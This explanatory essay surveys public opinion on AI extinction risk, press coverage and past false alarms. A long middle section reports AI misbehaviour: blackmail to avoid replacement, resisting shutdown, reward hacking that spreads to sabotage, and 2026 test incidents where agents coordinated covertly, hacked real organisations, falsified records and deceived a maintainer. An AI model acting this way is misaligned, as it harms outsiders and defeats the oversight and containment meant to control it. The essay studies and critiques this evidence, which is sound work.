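Films can make a danger easier to imagine, but they can also teach people to treat it as fiction. The evidence is better for the first effect, though it comes from a different risk. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans in 2004 after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which the climate collapses within days, and found that people who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who had not. The film seems to have raised concern even though its science was absurd. The usual explanation for ridicule of the AI warning is that people know it from films like *The Terminator*. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as a White House press secretary laughing at the warning in 2023.

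People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. Tornadoes make the news far more often than asthma deaths.

In three experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described present harms such as bias, and others described benefits. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe. This shows that coverage can raise concern, but not that it does so by making catastrophe easier to recall.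 Readers may also have taken the headlines as information, since learning that experts are worried is a reason to worry a little more.

Attributing human traits to chatbots could make the warning more believable too, since it is easier to imagine a plot by something that seems to have a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, says this is possible but that the causal role of such language still needs testing. Such attributions are common. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and that people who used it more were more likely to think so.

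In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. This is evidence against the theory that people fear AI mainly because they see a mind in it, since heavy users should then be among the most afraid. The evidence is weak, however, because people who dislike AI avoid using it. The results also depend on which question is asked. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, a higher share than average.

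Other research suggests that people are slow to prepare for disasters they have never experienced. The economist Justin Gallagher found that Americans buy more flood insurance in the year after a flood, then gradually let it lapse, although the danger has hardly changed. By this reasoning, people would underrate the risk of extinction, since nobody has experienced it. But the theory is based on floods, and the polls on AI fit it only partly. A public that could not believe in an unprecedented disaster would not give answers like 27% or 63%. People do seem reluctant to act on the belief, however. The voters who expected extinction still ranked other issues higher.

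### Distrust and party

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust might lead people to dismiss the warnings as marketing, or to believe them because such companies seem likely to lose control of a dangerous product.

Since 73% in the same poll were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the public as believing what AI leaders say about their technology, but many of the worried evidently do not trust those leaders. They may believe the warning because it comes from people with a reason to hide the danger, or they may have heard it elsewhere. A woman YouGov interviewed wanted AI companies kept out of decisions about the technology because profits influence those companies. No poll here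 shows that distrust causes the worry. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to a company, a university or a government.

Some people judge the warning by the kind of people who give it. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, calls this the "weirdo argument". He concedes that the circles around Yudkowsky include polyamorists and others whom an average newcomer would find strange, and he discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes. But he argues that none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, and that dressing better is no reason to prefer a messenger such as Jensen Huang.

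Political scientists have found that people with no firm opinion on an issue often adopt their party leaders' view. Americans divided along party lines over climate change after politicians did. Until recently, concern about AI did not appear to follow this pattern. In June 2025, half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychological studies, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that all the personal characteristics it measured together explained only 8% of the variation.

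Commentators also stressed how alike the parties were in the *Politico* poll, where 17% of each side thought destruction almost certain. The parties differed more in the share who saw at least a moderate risk, which was 72% of Kamala Harris's voters and 61% of Donald Trump's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap on a question from the following week, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

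President Trump had by then attacked the people who wanted a slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, so people may be starting to take cues from politicians on their side. But the trend since 2023 only partly fits that explanation. If conservatives were following Trump, their fear of extinction should have fallen clearly, but it dropped by only one point, while liberals' fear rose by 19. Party also seems to affect what people want done about AI more than what they expect from it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to harm the country, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

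### How the press covers the subject

Older studies of news coverage offer little evidence that journalists have mainly spread alarm about AI. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, and found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI, although worry about losing control of it had grown. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined 760 articles from six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how journalists covered the warnings of 2026.

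The reports on the *Politico* poll show how much a headline can add to a poll's findings. Public First had asked people to choose a level of risk, which did not measure terror. Landymore's headline still described most Americans as "terrified", and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* told Romanian readers that panic about AI was spreading around the world. Digi24 also wrote that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause in AI development, although support in its own figures ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

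Other outlets were more careful. Irtafax told readers that the results reflected public fears and were not a scientific estimate of the danger. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a commentator warned against treating majority opinion on extinction as a good guide to reality. This caution is right, since few respondents have examined the arguments. Majority opinion was no better a guide in the years when most people ignored the warning.

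### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Many critics also object that the coverage distracts from harms AI already causes. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI systems, argued that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues similarly argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms.

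Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this objection. Participants who read the catastrophic headlines did not become less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as they should have if extinction stories distract people. The experiments had enough participants that they would probably have detected a substantial distraction effect. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about extinction to begin with.

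However, the experiments measured only individuals' concern soon after they read a few headlines, so the results don't show what months of such stories would do. Participants also rated each concern separately, so they could be "very concerned" about every item on a list without having to choose among them. Institutions do have to choose, because their money and time are limited. If a legislative committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends six on extinction, only four remain for everything else, however much its members care about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions, funding and regulation.

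Public opinion in 2026 also gives the critics little support. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Their worry about a present harm and talk of extinction grew at the same time. Both may have risen because AI was in the news so much.

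The record of governments is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the 2023 statement on extinction, and it covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as severe risks. At the AI summit that Britain held days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about dangers linked to catastrophe, and the fourth was about harms to democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those present harms. Whether that was a sensible division of work or the distraction that critics describe depends on what those bodies and governments then did, which a survey of the public can't measure.

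## What AI systems have done without being told to

Evidence about how AI systems behave comes from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. Researchers can repeat and vary the experiments, but their design may lead the model to misbehave. Nobody planned the incidents, although the people running the tests made serious mistakes.

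### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of the email at a fictional firm. Each model had a harmless assignment, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

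Anthropic also ran the scenario with no threat of replacement and no conflict between goals, and the blackmail almost disappeared, so the models weren't threatening people at random. But some models still blackmailed when the replacement shared their goal. A system that pursued only its assignment would have had no reason to do that. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) proposes that these models respond to shutdown itself as a threat. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from many stories in which someone with a secret and a deadline uses the secret, and the emails set up the same situation.

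Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written in its reasoning. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it treated the situation as real and 6.5% of those in which it called the situation a test. This could mean that tests understate how often the model would resort to blackmail in a real situation. But Anthropic did not assign the belief at random, so the belief may not have caused the difference. In some runs, the model may simply go along with the whole story, both treating it as real and carrying out the blackmail.

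### The comparison with ape language

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticised this whole line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared experiments on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers collected such moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right answers, and funders soon withdrew from the field.

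Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, claiming to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

Many experiments lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers asked models to beat a strong chess program and counted how often the models "hacked" the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as a real finding. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and those may just be bad chess. In another experiment, researchers told models to do worse on a test, and they did, which mainly shows that models follow instructions.

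Some experiments are set up in ways that strongly encourage the behavior they report. A model told to finish its sums at all costs, and then told to shut down, has received contradictory instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a model that is supposed to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would consider that model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two. They add that Anthropic concedes in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

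The critics' last complaint is that one paper uses the word "pretending" 137 times about a model, although a language model can play many roles and may have no settled identity behind them. Playing a role convincingly doesn't show that a model has the character's goals, just as playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to commit crimes.

The critique is sound about the rates, because a figure of 96% in one contrived scenario is almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. The critique is less useful as reassurance, because a model that is only playing a role can still send the email. The blackmail study had also addressed part of the criticism in advance by reporting a rate for each model and including a version without the threat. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

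### Experiments with better controls

Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that models working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that was about to switch them off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment but told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models with many versions of the instructions. Clearer wording made a large difference, which suggests that ambiguous instructions explain part of the behaviour, but some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to, in the worst case 97% of the time.

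OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, measured covert rule-breaking across 26 tests. Training o3 to avoid this behavior cut its rate from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also produced more statements that it was probably being tested. When the researchers experimentally varied the model's awareness of being tested, it broke rules more often without that awareness. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests.

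In perhaps the most informative of these experiments, Anthropic varied the training rather than the scenario. Researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, and in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage code meant for AI safety research. In a comparison run, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The two runs differed by one instruction, which is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The result supports the worry that a flaw in the training score can cause misbehaviour in tasks unrelated to the one where the flaw occurred.

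Even a well-controlled experiment can't show how models behave when nobody has designed the situation to elicit misbehavior. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of this.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

In the largest incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking puzzles, in early July. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

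If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. But among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. Whether an agent joined thus depended largely on whether it had found the others. The 700 agents that joined were reading the same messages, and about 95% of them were copies of a single unreleased research model, so their decisions were not independent. The figure of 700 is therefore good evidence of how quickly such behaviour can spread among copies of one model, though not of how common it is among AI systems.

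The conditions were unusual. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and these made up 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved puzzle was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. Many of the unsolved puzzles probably had no legitimate solution. The agents most involved also had very large budgets, so they could keep trying for days.

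METR and Redwood examined logs in which agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent justified carrying on by noting that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. The logs contradict earlier reports that played down what the agents understood. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in July that they were just completing a task and may not have considered their work cheating.

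The investigators also tried to infer the agents' motives. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the automatic scorer and 89 in finding solutions. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI's account emphasizes looking up solutions more. The difference matters because looking up answers is cheating on a test, while studying the scorer is an attempt to control how the work gets judged. But the investigators admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and AI systems classified the agents' motives.

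In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found only small trials of this, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from humans. Only three to six agents in about 1,300 transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

Some agents behaved better. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered the email manipulative. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure until a fellow agent sent it the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. This suggests that some agents could recognise a limit without recognising who had the authority to lift it.

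Outsiders know much of this only through an investigation that OpenAI partly controlled. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removal. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resemble questions METR had already published. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

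### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company found three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs. In each, a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company raised the count to four models in its later share prospectus.

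The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic found the incidents within days of starting to look, but it started about three months after the first one.

The press described the same events very differently. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a "configuration error" had given them internet access. If that explanation is right, "broke out" is misleading, because Anthropic had left a way out by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had to defeat barriers.

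Anthropic also says that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. That makes the breaches weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that attacks what it takes to be part of the exercise is doing roughly what its operator asked. The breaches were no less dangerous to the victims, though, since a system that can't tell an exercise from the real world can do damage while following its instructions.

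### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In late July, AISI tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. *Scientific American* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically told to deceive.

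Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in a sample of this size, would be roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. But they weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

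The average also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Zero cases in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%, so the other models may be less safe than they look. Even so, a single figure for "AI agents" would not describe any of these models well.

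The 8.2% rate comes from tests in which AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking, so it does not represent ordinary use. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The rate in Anthropic's review was one incident in about 47,000 runs, and AISI's was nearly 4,000 times as high. The most likely reason is that the model had no way to reach the internet in most of Anthropic's runs. Counting every run makes sense for measuring how often tests harm outsiders, but measuring how often an agent takes an opportunity requires counting only the runs that offered one, and we can't tell from Anthropic's total how many did.

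Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that a second independent firm disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI, also involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models.

### Careless people or a system's own choice

Many commentators blame the people who ran the tests. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, wrote that AISI had accidentally attacked other companies. Plenty of evidence supports this reading. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and errors in some of its instructions led agents to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds. AISI had also never told the agents to leave real people alone.

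OpenAI had even more warning. An agent left the first improvised note for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, security staff removed the board without understanding what it meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards the company uses for its customers, which it had not applied to these tests, would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

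Others put less weight on the opportunity than on the fact that an agent took it and attacked strangers. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted. AISI found that its faulty instructions did not fully explain the agents' conduct, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

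How often an AI system takes unauthorised actions depends on both the model and how carefully it is set up. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took such actions in a far larger share of runs than the other models did. OpenAI found afterwards that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the puzzles with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Other researchers should check that figure, which comes from the company's own test, but there is little reason to doubt that the change reduced the tendency.

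The incidents therefore could not have happened without both a system inclined to take such steps and people who left it free to take them. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The inclination also has a human cause. OpenAI found that in one training run behind its research model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The company's scoring may have helped to create a model that breaks into other companies, though nobody at OpenAI wanted one. This fits Anthropic's experiment, in which learning to cheat at programming led to wider misbehaviour.

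Human error is also a less reassuring explanation when it keeps recurring. Within a few months, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all failed to contain their agents. Another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions in September, after the company had strengthened its safeguards.

Most of the cases fall at or near the third grade of the four-grade scale of autonomy, which runs from following a fixed rule to pursuing a goal that nobody assigned. At the third grade, a system takes unauthorised steps towards a goal it was assigned.

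| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail experiment, 2025 | Third | Nobody allowed blackmail, though the scenario left few other options |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Third, with hints of the fourth | Agents knew that the target was out of bounds; some worked for the group instead of on their own task |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Between second and third | The models had permission to attack, but took real targets for simulated ones |
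| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Third | The task was to solve a challenge, and nobody had allowed the agent to deceive real people |

AISI can't yet say when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. If Mythos 5 believed throughout that the maintainer was part of the exercise, its case would be more like Anthropic's three cases.

### Whether the agents had aims of their own

The hints of the fourth grade come from the message board. Agents there risked ruining their own scores to gather information for others. One was reluctant to waste its remaining budget but reasoned that the result had "high value to many" and apparently went ahead. Another noted that it had drifted from its puzzle into work for the "swarm". Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed a general interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 mentioned helping their peers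 or the group.

OpenAI had assigned none of this, and the interest in credentials looks like instrumental convergence. But nearly all the work still served the shared goal of getting a passing score, which came from the assignment. OpenAI also trains some of its agents to cooperate, and believes the habit spread to situations where it did not want cooperation.

An agent with a lasting aim would keep pursuing it when given a different task. No published result from these incidents shows whether the same agents would go on collecting credentials if researchers gave them an unrelated assignment with no puzzles and no scorer. Agents repeatedly improvised message boards from May onwards, including after OpenAI had removed one, so the model evidently had a stable tendency to do so. But a model can use the same means repeatedly without having any goal beyond its current task.

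The evidence that agents can resist correction is also thin. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and at least two decided to wait. Most of the attackers had stopped by then, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs. AISI shut down every run within about an hour of its first alert. Mythos 5 came closest to resisting when it edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. It also considered adopting a new identity.

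Between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI then stopped the runs and locked the model away, and nobody has reported that an agent used its new access to prevent this. Stopping the agents was fairly easy once people tried, but recognising the problem took longer. AISI needed up to three days and Anthropic about three months. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed the messages about two weeks after the first improvised note, but almost ten weeks passed before a security alert led the company to uncover what the agents were doing.

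These agents were not trying hard to hide from people, so the delays are weak evidence of how long it would take to notice agents that did try hard. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. That question was not in the agreed scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

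## Whether past false alarms count against this one

Because the incidents of 2026 can't settle whether people will lose control of much more capable AI systems, many people look at how earlier forecasts of technological disaster turned out. People have often predicted that a new technology would destroy civilisation, and so far they have always been wrong. Some conclude that the warning about AI is unlikely to be right either.

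### The argument from the record

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) makes a careful version of this argument. He finds no widespread fear before the First World War that technology would end civilisation. In the 1860s British intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918, writers and politicians across the West expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocking out the sun), overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

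Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe, usually correctly, something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, relying on assumptions they can't justify. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. On AI, he thinks believers go wrong when they move from saying a superintelligence could kill everyone to saying one will arrive soon.

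In *Frontier Panic*, another Palladium essay, Wakefield (2026) adds that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. This would make sense if people always feared some catastrophe and only changed which one. But she was writing weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which had given people a new reason to worry about AI in particular.

Landau-Taylor accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His history therefore supports asking for a complete argument before believing the warning, but not dismissing that argument without examining it.

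Some of the failed predictions were also partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, and Landau-Taylor points out that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. But bombers destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and a government that had ignored Baldwin because he exaggerated would have been unprepared. Those who predict extinction from AI could similarly be wrong about extinction but right that people will lose control of some AI systems.

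### Famine, asbestos, ozone and the year 2000

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere did kill millions, but world food production grew faster than the population, largely because farmers adopted high-yielding wheat and rice. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning averted the disaster, because plant breeders had started developing these crops in the 1940s and he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs".

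By contrast, early warnings about asbestos were right. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and the World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. Asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, so anyone who had judged the warning in 1910 by the number of confirmed deaths would have thought it overblown.

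In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs two years later. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues found that without restrictions about two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Landau-Taylor cites CFCs among the problems that industry proved able to solve, but industry solved this one after scientists had raised the alarm and governments had acted.

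Even the response to the ozone hole came late. Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists the ozone hole and asbestos among the cases in a European Environment Agency volume on neglected warnings.

Successful prevention can look like a false alarm, because in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. Identifying a false alarm requires evidence that the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted. For ozone depletion, there is good evidence that precautions prevented harm, including the ozone hole itself and its slow recovery since emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell.

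People dispute whether the year 2000 computer problem was a false alarm. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics note that Italy and Russia prepared far less and also avoided disaster. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made elsewhere. The fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Repairs were clearly necessary, but nobody has shown that they needed to be so extensive.

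If AI companies and governments take strong precautions and no disaster follows, people will probably have the same argument about AI. People who believed the warning will then need evidence like the ozone hole, such as faults that testers found and developers fixed. If they simply credit precautions whenever a disaster doesn't happen, the warning becomes impossible to refute.

### How many alleged false alarms were false

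In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases in which critics claimed regulators had overreacted to false warnings about health or the environment. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67–95%), that the suspected risk did not exist.

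| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Critics were thus wrong to call the alarm false in at least 28 of the 88 cases. The share of warnings that are false may still be higher than 4 in 88, because the definition excludes false warnings that didn't lead to regulation. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it doesn't meet the definition because no government restricted the vaccine. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, one in eight was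 false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, the share would be 15 in 43, or 35%. That is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of Hansen and Tickner's study for labelling highly uncertain risks as real. He argued that its criteria sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as established facts. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their finding that genuine false alarms were rare. Their study is good evidence that people use the label "false alarm" too freely, but it is weaker evidence about how often warnings are true, and none of its cases was a forecast of human extinction.

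The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In early 1976 soldiers at an American army base caught a new flu strain resembling the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. President Ford ordered vaccine for the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme over a rare nerve disease linked to the vaccine, which about 40 million people had received by then. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer. That would have avoided most of the injuries but might have left too little time to vaccinate people.

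### Experts whom people ignored

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy looked for ways to recognise true warnings early. They studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters and been ignored, and called them Cassandras after the prophet in Greek myth. One was Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges and concluded that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina.

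In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says he and Eddy assess a warning by looking at the person who gives it, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. Their Cassandras were typically proven technical experts who relied on data and felt personally responsible for speaking up. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017) lists more of their 24 factors, including a predicted event that has never happened before, responsibility spread among so many officials that nobody acts, and an expert with an off-putting personality.

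Much of this fits the warning about AI, and the book includes AI among its current concerns. But a trait shared by experts who were right helps identify true warnings only if it is less common among experts who were wrong, and the book has little about failed warnings. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who picks shares for a living, objects that most of the thousands of competent people who warn that some company is in trouble deserve to be ignored. The blogger also applied the book's factors to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of its examples of a true warning, and found that those warnings would have received fairly low priority.

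Clarke's own forecasts show how hard this is. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he told an audience that the sea could rise six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075, far above the consensus. At today's rate of about half a centimetre a year, it would rise by roughly a quarter of a metre by 2075. He told the same audience that true Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. This is his most useful criterion for judging warnings about AI, though it works better for reports of what agents have done than for forecasts of extinction.

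### Choosing what to compare

How much past false alarms count against this one depends on which past cases one compares with AI, and each comparison fits only partly. Every prediction that technology would end civilisation has failed so far. Scientists' warnings about their own work have a mixed record. In 1945 Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned correctly that misusing it would breed resistant bacteria. The biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 later judged most of their fears exaggerated. People who believe the warnings about AI sometimes compare it instead with the arrival of humans and what then happened to other species, which suggests a much worse outlook.

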